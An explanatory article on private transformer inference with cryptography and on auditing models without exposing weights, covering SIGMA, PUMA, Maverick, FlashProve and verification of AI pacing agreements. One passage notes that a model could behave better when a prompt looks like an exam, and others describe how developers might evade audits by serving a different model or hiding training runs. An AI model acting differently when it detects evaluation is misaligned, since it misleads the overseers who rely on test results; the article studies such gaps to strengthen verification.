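In unprotected inference, the nonlinear steps take little time compared with the matrix multiplications. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that cryptography reverses this. With secret sharing, a matrix multiplication takes a single round of messages once the parties have prepared some shared randomness. An exponential or a division takes many rounds because the parties have to build it out of multiplications and comparisons. Homomorphic encryption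 avoids these rounds but allows only a limited number of multiplications in sequence before the server must refresh the ciphertext, a slow operation called bootstrapping. The most demanding layer therefore depends on the method. GELU requires a lot of communication under secret sharing, but a short polynomial approximates it well enough for homomorphic encryption. Under homomorphic encryption, the inverse square root in layer normalisation uses the most multiplications in sequence.

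Many systems save time by changing these functions. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 40 approximate the model, 14 modify it, and only seven compute it exactly.

In image networks, the linear layers can take most of the time instead. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this in a hybrid that runs the linear layers under homomorphic encryption and computes ReLU with the comparison protocol from CrypTFlow2.

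### What has replaced garbling

For the nonlinear layers, most designers have moved to methods that send less data than a garbled circuit. One method, which CrypTFlow2 introduced for image networks, compares values using oblivious transfer. BumbleBee, a two-party transformer system published in 2025 by Wen-jie Lu and colleagues, combines protocols of this kind with homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications.

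Function secret sharing splits a function, instead of a number, into two keys. Suppose the parties hold shares of x and want shares of f(x). A dealer, trusted not to collude with either party, picks a random number r, gives each party a share of it, and prepares two keys for the function g(z) = f(z − r). The parties add their shares of x and r and exchange the results, so both learn z = x + r, which looks random. Each then evaluates its key at z. The two results add up to g(z), which equals f(x), and neither key alone reveals r. The parties exchange little data online, but the keys are large and, like a garbled circuit, can be used only once. SIGMA, a 2024 system by Kanav Gupta and colleagues, runs language models this way. Without a dealer, generating the keys becomes a bottleneck, which *KORD* (2026) addresses with a protocol and hardware designed together.

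*PUMA* (2023) adds a third computing party. It splits each number x into x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and gives each party two of the three parts. The product xy is then the sum of nine terms xᵢyⱼ, and for every term at least one party holds both factors. The parties can therefore compute all nine terms without interacting and need only a short exchange to put the result back into shared form. However, any two parties who pool their parts can reconstruct all the numbers.

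A few private transformer systems still use garbled circuits. *CipherFormer* (Wang and Kuang, 2024) combines them with homomorphic encryption because other private transformers need hundreds of rounds of communication, which makes them slow over long distances. *APINT* (Cho, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same combination, which preserves the model's accuracy but is very slow. Earlier work had focused on speeding up the encryption, leaving the garbled circuits as the bottleneck, so *APINT* redesigns the protocol and adds a hardware accelerator for garbling.

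Garbling suits specialized hardware because the order of the gates never depends on the data, so a compiler can plan every memory access before the computation starts. *HAAC* (2022) uses this to keep its chip design simple, with fast gate units and no conventional cache management, while still running any garbled program. But an accelerator cannot shrink the encrypted tables. At 32 bytes per AND gate, a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry the tables for at most 39 million AND gates a second, no matter how fast the chips are.

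Yu and colleagues measured a similar limit with homomorphic encryption. When they added a commercial accelerator to Cheetah, an earlier hybrid system, it ran only 1.37 times faster overall, because the machines spent most of the remaining time sending ciphertexts. Packing the results into fewer ciphertexts then made the accelerated system up to 4.2 times faster.

### How far private inference has scaled

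Das and colleagues collected 62 systems for private transformer inference published between 2022 and mid-2026. The largest model they ran under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (SIGMA). That maximum has not increased since, while unprotected models have passed a trillion parameters.

The count leaves out two larger results. CryptoMoE ran a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 2.8 billion of its parameters for each token. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it. Even without these results, the 13-billion figure is generous, because it mixes systems with different security assumptions and different ways of counting time.

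Those differences make it hard to tell which system is fastest. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems against eight conditions, including the type of model, what the system hides, whom each party must trust, how far the system alters the model, and what the reported time includes. Only 395 pairs had compatible workloads, and only one pair met all eight conditions. That pair was NEXUS, which relies on homomorphic encryption alone, and Euston, whose developers had reimplemented NEXUS for comparison.

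The exact number of comparable pairs depends on some debatable labels. To check the labels, Das and colleagues had a language model extract the same information from the papers. It agreed with the human reader on the arrangement of parties in only 63 per cent of papers and on changes to the model in 74 per cent, and these two conditions cause most of the conflicts. The researchers reviewed every disagreement and corrected 4 per cent of the entries. Even if every missing detail counted in favour of a match, only 93 pairs would be comparable.

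The systems vary less in security. Fifty-five protect only against semi-honest parties, four protect against malicious ones, and three are unclear. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built one of the four malicious-secure systems, *Mosformer*, which uses function secret sharing among three parties. They report online speeds comparable to those of semi-honest systems, but on BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current language models.

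Das and colleagues estimated the cost of larger models by extrapolating from published measurements. The table gives the cost of one generated token under each system's own assumptions. Only the figures for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters come from published results.

| System | Assumptions | Measure | Published, 7–13B | Projected, 70B | Projected, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer; GPUs; online phase only | Time | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
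| | | Online traffic | 12–19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| | | Dealer's keys | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA | Three parties; 20 Gbit/s local network; all phases | Time | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| | | Traffic | 2.1 GB | 21 GB | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, no helper; CPUs; all phases | Time | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| | | Traffic | 5.6 GB | 18 GB | 43 GB |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption; four A100 GPUs | Time per query in a batch of 32 | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
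| | | Time for a single query | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

The published results are much better than garbling everything. BumbleBee's 5.6 GB per token is about a forty-thousandth of the 220 terabytes estimated above. But the projected times are still three to five orders of magnitude longer than the tens of milliseconds per token that an unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes.

SIGMA looks fastest partly because its times exclude key delivery. For a 70-billion-parameter model, sending the keys would take about 20 minutes over a 9.4-gigabit link, ten times as long as the online phase. PUMA's time is for the second token, so it excludes most of the work of processing the prompt. NEXUS reaches 52 seconds only when the work is spread across 32 queries, and Das and colleagues calculated its single-query time by removing that saving. SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee would also be much slower over a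 slow connection. At 100 megabits per second, sending BumbleBee's projected traffic for one token of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 24 minutes, and sending SIGMA's would take 77 minutes.

The projections are most reliable for SIGMA, because its developers had published measurements for several model sizes. Das and colleagues fitted a power law to the three smaller models, which predicted the time for the 13-billion-parameter model to within 7.7 per cent. Where a system had only one measurement of a large model, they had to assume how time and traffic grow with model size. Their figures for BumbleBee imply that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and traffic with its square root. A 405-billion-parameter model is also 31 times larger than any model measured, and a memory limit or a change of encryption settings could break the trend. The projected orders of magnitude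 are therefore more reliable than the exact times.

### Large models with public weights

Much of this overhead comes from hiding the weights from the client. Many strong models now have public weights, and their users need a server only because they lack the hardware to run them. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) is designed for this case. The server does the matrix multiplications and the client computes the nonlinear layers in ordinary arithmetic, so softmax requires neither garbling nor secret sharing.

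In Maverick, the client can hide its input x much as it does in MiniONN, by sending x + r for a random-looking r. The server returns M(x + r), where M is a weight matrix, and the client subtracts Mr to get Mx. MiniONN needs homomorphic encryption to prepare Mr because the weights are secret. Maverick's client knows M, but computing Mr for an arbitrary r would be as much work as computing Mx. The client therefore uses r = Ge, where G is a fixed public matrix and e is a secret vector with only about 160 nonzero entries. Anyone can compute MG once in advance, and the client then gets Mr as (MG)e, a combination of about 160 columns of MG. Privacy depends on the assumption that Ge is indistinguishable from random numbers, a variant of the standard learning parity with noise assumption.

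Maverick also lets the client check the server's answers. To test whether y = Mx, the client could pick a random vector c and compare (cᵀM)x with cᵀy, but computing cᵀM takes as much work as the original multiplication. A vector with few nonzero entries would take less work but would usually miss an error in a single entry of y. Merbaum and colleagues therefore apply an error-correcting code, which spreads even one wrong entry across a large share of a longer vector. If the code spreads any error over at least half the positions, a random check of 31 positions misses it with a probability of about one in a billion, and the client can repeat the check. Anyone can also compute the coded version of M in advance.

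The result for Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model, covers only verification. In this mode, the server sees the prompt, runs the whole model and streams the output of every matrix multiplication to the client, which repeats the nonlinear steps and checks the multiplications. Over a 1-gigabit connection, a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU received 24 to 33. Because Llama 4 is a mixture of experts, the server sends less data per token than for Qwen3-32B, a model a twelfth of its size.

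The laptop needs only 3.3 GB of storage for Llama 4 if it reuses its secret checks. Drawing new checks requires the coded weights, which take up 256 GB for Qwen3-32B. Maverick also rounds weights and inputs to integers. On a standard text, this changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, by at most 0.2 per cent.

Hiding the prompt requires a much faster connection. The client must send a masked input and wait for the reply at every matrix multiplication, which means 257 rounds per token for Qwen3-32B. At the 10-millisecond round trip used in the laptop tests, waiting alone would take about 2.6 seconds per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore tested privacy between GPUs inside one machine, where a trusted GPU acts as the client and hands work to an untrusted one.

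In a comparison on the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B, Maverick generated 18 to 22 tokens per second with one untrusted GPU. MOSAIC, another 2026 system for outsourcing work to untrusted GPUs, generated 1.8 with three. MOSAIC also hides the weights from the untrusted GPUs, which Maverick does not, but it adds noise to the results and does not check them. The speeds are not fully comparable, because Maverick had prepared its masks beforehand, while MOSAIC's time includes making them.

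*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol with the same goal. According to Merbaum and colleagues, this protocol needs much less client storage but relies on two servers that do not collude.

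## Can an auditor check a model without seeing its weights?

A developer wants to keep its weights secret, because anyone who has them can copy the model. An auditor wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. Both want to know the model's score on the test. Yao's protocol fits this situation well because it computes a shared result from two secret inputs.

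Suppose a regulator requires a medical model to answer at least 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. An audit by two-party computation could take four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The auditor writes the questions and the answer key.
3. The parties agree on a circuit that takes the weights, questions and key as inputs. It checks the weights against the commitment, runs the model on every question, counts the correct answers and outputs 1 if there are at least 900.
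4. The auditor garbles the circuit. The developer obtains the labels for its weights by oblivious transfer, evaluates the circuit and returns the output label.

The circuit grades the model's answers, so the auditor never sees them and cannot train a copy of the model on them. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit about the weights, and a score out of 1,000 reveals at most about ten bits. But nobody can read the answers to find out why a model failed. A test with free-text answers would also probably need a second language model inside the circuit to grade them.

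The auditor and the model's owner both have a reason to cheat, so the protocol must withstand malicious parties. SIGMA protects only against semi-honest parties, and an audit using it would still be slow. At 38 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, 1,000 one-token answers would take nearly 11 hours and use up about 420 terabytes of the dealer's keys.

### Proposals for private audits

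In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues proposed two uses that resemble this audit. Outside researchers could run agreed computations on a company's model without being able to copy it. People affected by a deployed model could get cryptographic evidence that its predictions come from the version that passed an audit. The paper also gives a reason to limit what auditors see, since an inspector with full access becomes one more party who could misuse the information.

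Bluemke and colleagues mention garbled circuits once, in a list of tools that keep inputs private. Their proposals concern secure computation and related methods in general. Their working example is a project to let outside researchers audit recommender systems at Twitter and Microsoft through PySyft, a software library originally written for training models on data that stay with their owners.

Other proposals rely on zero-knowledge proofs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which a developer runs its model on a test set and publishes the score with a proof that the score is correct. The scheme hides the weights, but the developer needs the test questions to make the proof, so it suits public benchmarks better than secret tests.

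ZkAudit, published in 2024 by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, extends such proofs to training. The developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then request the result of any agreed computation on the data or the model, such as a check for a copyrighted image in the training set, and receive it with a proof. The developer must reveal the model's architecture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than language models.

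### Are these the real weights?

The commitment is meant to stop a developer from entering a harmless substitute model, but checking it inside a garbled circuit can take more work than running the model. SHA-256, a standard hash function, needs about 22,600 AND gates for every 64 bytes. Hashing 7 billion 8-bit weights would therefore take about 2.5 trillion AND gates, or 79 terabytes of garbled tables at 32 bytes per gate. Garbling the same model's computation for one token takes about 34 terabytes.

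A cheaper check treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. The developer commits to the polynomial

p(X) = w₁X + w₂X² + … + wₙXⁿ

and enters the weights into the secure computation. Only then do the parties pick a random point β. They compute p(β) from the entered weights and compare it with the value that the commitment proves. Two different polynomials of degree n agree at no more than n points, so with 7 billion weights and 2¹²⁸ possible values of β, a substitute passes with a probability of about 2 in 10²⁹. One extra random coefficient keeps p(β) from revealing anything about the weights.

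*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, an audit framework built around an efficient check of this general kind, in which parties verify inputs against short commitments. Arc allows audits long after a model makes a prediction. Suppose several banks train a credit model on their combined data, and the model denies a customer a loan. At training time, Arc produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to the banks' data. When the model makes its prediction, Arc adds the customer's data and the result to the receipt. If the customer later asks for an explanation, the parties run the audit under secure computation, and the receipt shows whether they entered the same data and model as before.

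Arc protects against malicious parties as long as at least one of the parties running the secure computation is honest. Its audits also have identifiable abort, which means that if someone sabotages the computation, the honest parties learn who did it. Without this, a developer whose model was about to fail could crash the audit and blame the network.

Arc's overhead depends mainly on the input check. Lycklama and colleagues found that their check was up to 10,000 times faster than older ones based on hashing or homomorphic commitments, and used up to a million times less data. These are best-case ratios, and they cover only the check. The parties must still run the audit function itself under secure computation, which is the bigger obstacle for a large language model. Arc works with many kinds of secure computation, and the most efficient ones for machine learning use secret sharing instead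 of garbling.

### Does passing predict behaviour in use?

A certificate can mislead even when the weights are the right ones. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer could obtain a valid certificate of over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data for a model that scored under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. The zero-knowledge proof was sound, but it certified the score on only one fixed dataset, and the security definitions in use did not require the score to hold on any other.

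To fix this, Luck and colleagues wrote stricter definitions, under which a certificate must also hold for new data from the same distribution. They designed a general template for audit protocols and proved that the template meets these definitions.

In the two-party audit, the order of the steps gives some of this protection. If the auditor draws the questions at random after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer cannot have fitted the model to them. Ordinary statistics then apply. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the number of questions n needed to measure accuracy to within ε, except with probability δ, is

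n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 2,944 questions, an auditor can estimate a model's score to within three percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, whatever the model's size. Keeping the questions secret also lets the auditor reuse them, although a developer who submits many versions and sees each exact score could slowly tune a model to the test. Releasing only a pass or fail result slows this tuning.

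The guarantee covers only questions like those in the test. A medical model could pass on textbook questions and do badly on questions worded the way patients write them. It could also behave better when a prompt looks like an exam. No cryptographic protocol would detect this, because the protocol would correctly compute the model's good answers.

### Is the audited model the deployed one?

A developer can pass an audit with one model and serve another. To rule this out, the developer would have to show that the model replying to users has the weights it committed to for the audit.

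FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026, produces such proofs for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers also have a reason to want these proofs, which would expose an insider or intruder who tampered with the model during deployment.

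The prover records the intermediate values of the computation and, like Maverick, uses an error-correcting code to spread out any error. It then commits to the record with a hash tree. A hash of that commitment determines which positions the prover must reveal, so the prover cannot direct the check to the parts it computed honestly. Random masks prevent the revealed positions from exposing the weights.

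The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

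The published speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU is easy to misread. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, and that by default each proof checks one token, the model's top choice after the window. The timings in Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, confirm what the rate counts. A batch takes at least 221 seconds, and

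24 × 1,024 tokens / 221 seconds ≈ 111 tokens per second

The figure therefore includes all the text the model reads. The default setting checks 24 output tokens per batch, or one every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice.

The overhead is 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) specifies that the baseline is prefill, in which a model reads a whole prompt in parallel.

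FlashProve also proves a slightly different computation from the one that providers run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve replaces the model with an integer version. Solberg reports that the integer version's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model would fail the default check on about that share of tokens, so an auditor would have to judge the failure rate instead of treating one failure as proof of cheating. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

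Two other systems from November 2026 handle this mismatch in opposite ways. Sable requires the provider to serve the integer model itself, and its proof covers every token of a reply, as well as the sampling and the stopping point. It proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

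FlashProve-Next leaves the floating-point model unchanged and checks random pieces of the computation to within rounding error. By default, it can accept a reply even if the wrong pieces account for just under half of the compute. Song argues that the check still catches cheating that would save a provider substantial money, because switching to a smaller model makes nearly every piece wrong.

The FlashProve test demonstrated speed but not a closed deployment, because Llama 4 Maverick's weights are public. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but Pogorelec reports a caution from Anthropic that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

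### Verification from private inference

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes another way to check that a server ran the right model. If the server already runs a model on inputs it cannot read, the client can hide among them a few extra tokens for which it knows the right model's output. The server cannot tell these checks from the real request, so it cannot run the right model only on the checks. The method works with secret sharing or homomorphic encryption and adds only the computation for those few tokens.

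This check adds little overhead only for a client that already uses private inference. The client also needs reference answers from the real model, which an auditor could collect during the audit. The check is statistical, and it works well against a provider that swaps the whole model but poorly against one that changes a small part of the computation.

Garbled circuits can produce zero-knowledge proofs directly, as Marek Jawurek, Florian Kerschbaum and Claudio Orlandi showed in 2013. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its committed weights pass a public test:

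1. The auditor garbles a circuit that outputs 1 if the weights match the commitment and pass the test.
2. The developer gets the labels for its weights by oblivious transfer and evaluates the circuit, which leaves it with one output label.
3. The developer commits to that label without revealing it.
4. The auditor reveals all the randomness behind the garbled circuit, and the developer checks that it is the agreed one.
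5. The developer reveals the label. If it is the label for 1, the auditor accepts.

The developer could have obtained that label only by evaluating the circuit on weights that pass. The auditor cannot cheat with a different circuit, because the developer checks the circuit before revealing anything. One copy of the circuit is enough because the auditor has no secret input. In ordinary two-party computation, opening the circuit would expose the garbler's input, which is why cut-and-choose needs many copies.

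The developer knows every bit in the computation, so the circuit doesn't have to hide intermediate values. With half gates, each AND gate then takes 16 bytes instead of 32. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 110 terabytes per token instead of 220, which is still far too much. Unlike a FlashProve proof, which anyone can check, this proof convinces only the auditor who took part, because that auditor knows both output labels and could forge the transcript.

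In principle, an auditor could use the same sequence with secret questions if it was willing to stop using them afterwards. The garbling would then have to hide intermediate values again, which takes the full 32 bytes per gate. The developer would learn the questions in the fourth step, after it had committed to the label for its result.

### Hardware and human auditors

A trusted execution environment can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. The developer loads encrypted weights, the auditor loads encrypted questions, and the hardware attests which program it ran and releases only the score. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025 that runs benchmarks on Llama 3.1 this way. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on H100 GPUs and found that the trusted execution environment slowed most typical queries by less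 than 7 per cent.

In exchange, Song points out, both parties must trust the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical traces such as memory traffic. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the machine is in its own data centre.

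Companies can also let people test their models directly. Independent evaluators already test the major labs' models, as Constantin notes, and some work inside the company. They can read answers, follow up on surprises and change the test halfway through, none of which a fixed circuit allows. But outsiders then have to trust the evaluators' judgement and trust that the developer gave them adequate access.

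| Method | What stays hidden | Who must be trusted | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party computation | Weights and questions | Neither party, with malicious security; SIGMA needs semi-honest parties and a dealer | 13 billion parameters | 38 seconds and 419 GB of keys per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, but not questions | Nobody, if the cryptography and code are sound | 400 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times ordinary GPU time |
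| Trusted hardware | Weights and questions | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access | 70 billion parameters | Usually under 7 per cent |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Whatever their access excludes | The evaluators, and the staff who give them access | Any model the developer runs | Mostly staff time |

An evaluator could combine these methods by testing a model manually, recording its commitment, and later using proofs of inference to confirm that users get the same model.

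### Checking an agreement to slow AI

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that limit how fast developers build stronger models. Razzaq says the proofs are intended to let a regulator confirm that a company's hardware is serving inference. Whether an agreement could rely on checks of inference alone is disputed.

The argument in favour is that such an agreement would let companies keep earning money from existing models, and that a regulator can use proofs to check compliance without seeing trade secrets. The regulator would keep a list of commitments to approved models. Companies would commit to a log of their replies, and the regulator would pick some at random and require proof that an approved model produced them. If 1 per cent of the replies came from an unapproved model and each check reliably detected such replies,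 459 checks would find at least one with 99 per cent probability. At FlashProve's published rate, those checks would take one H100 about 70 minutes. The default setting would need many more checks, because two models often produce the same single token.

The main objection is that a proof shows where a reply came from but not what else the chips did. A company could leave a secret training run out of the log, and sampling the log would not reveal it. To rule this out, the regulator would have to account for the full computing capacity of every known chip, for example by comparing the logged work with power use. It would also need another way to find undeclared chips.

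Inference also contributes to training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. A company could generate those answers on chips that pass every inference check, then train on them elsewhere. An agreement could limit this by capping companies' internal inference, but proofs of which model ran do not show how anyone used its output.

Supporters can reply that partial checks still help, because a chip shown to be busy serving customers is not available for training. This is true only if the regulator knows how much work the chip can do. Proofs of training would address the objection more directly, but those in ZkAudit cover only small models.
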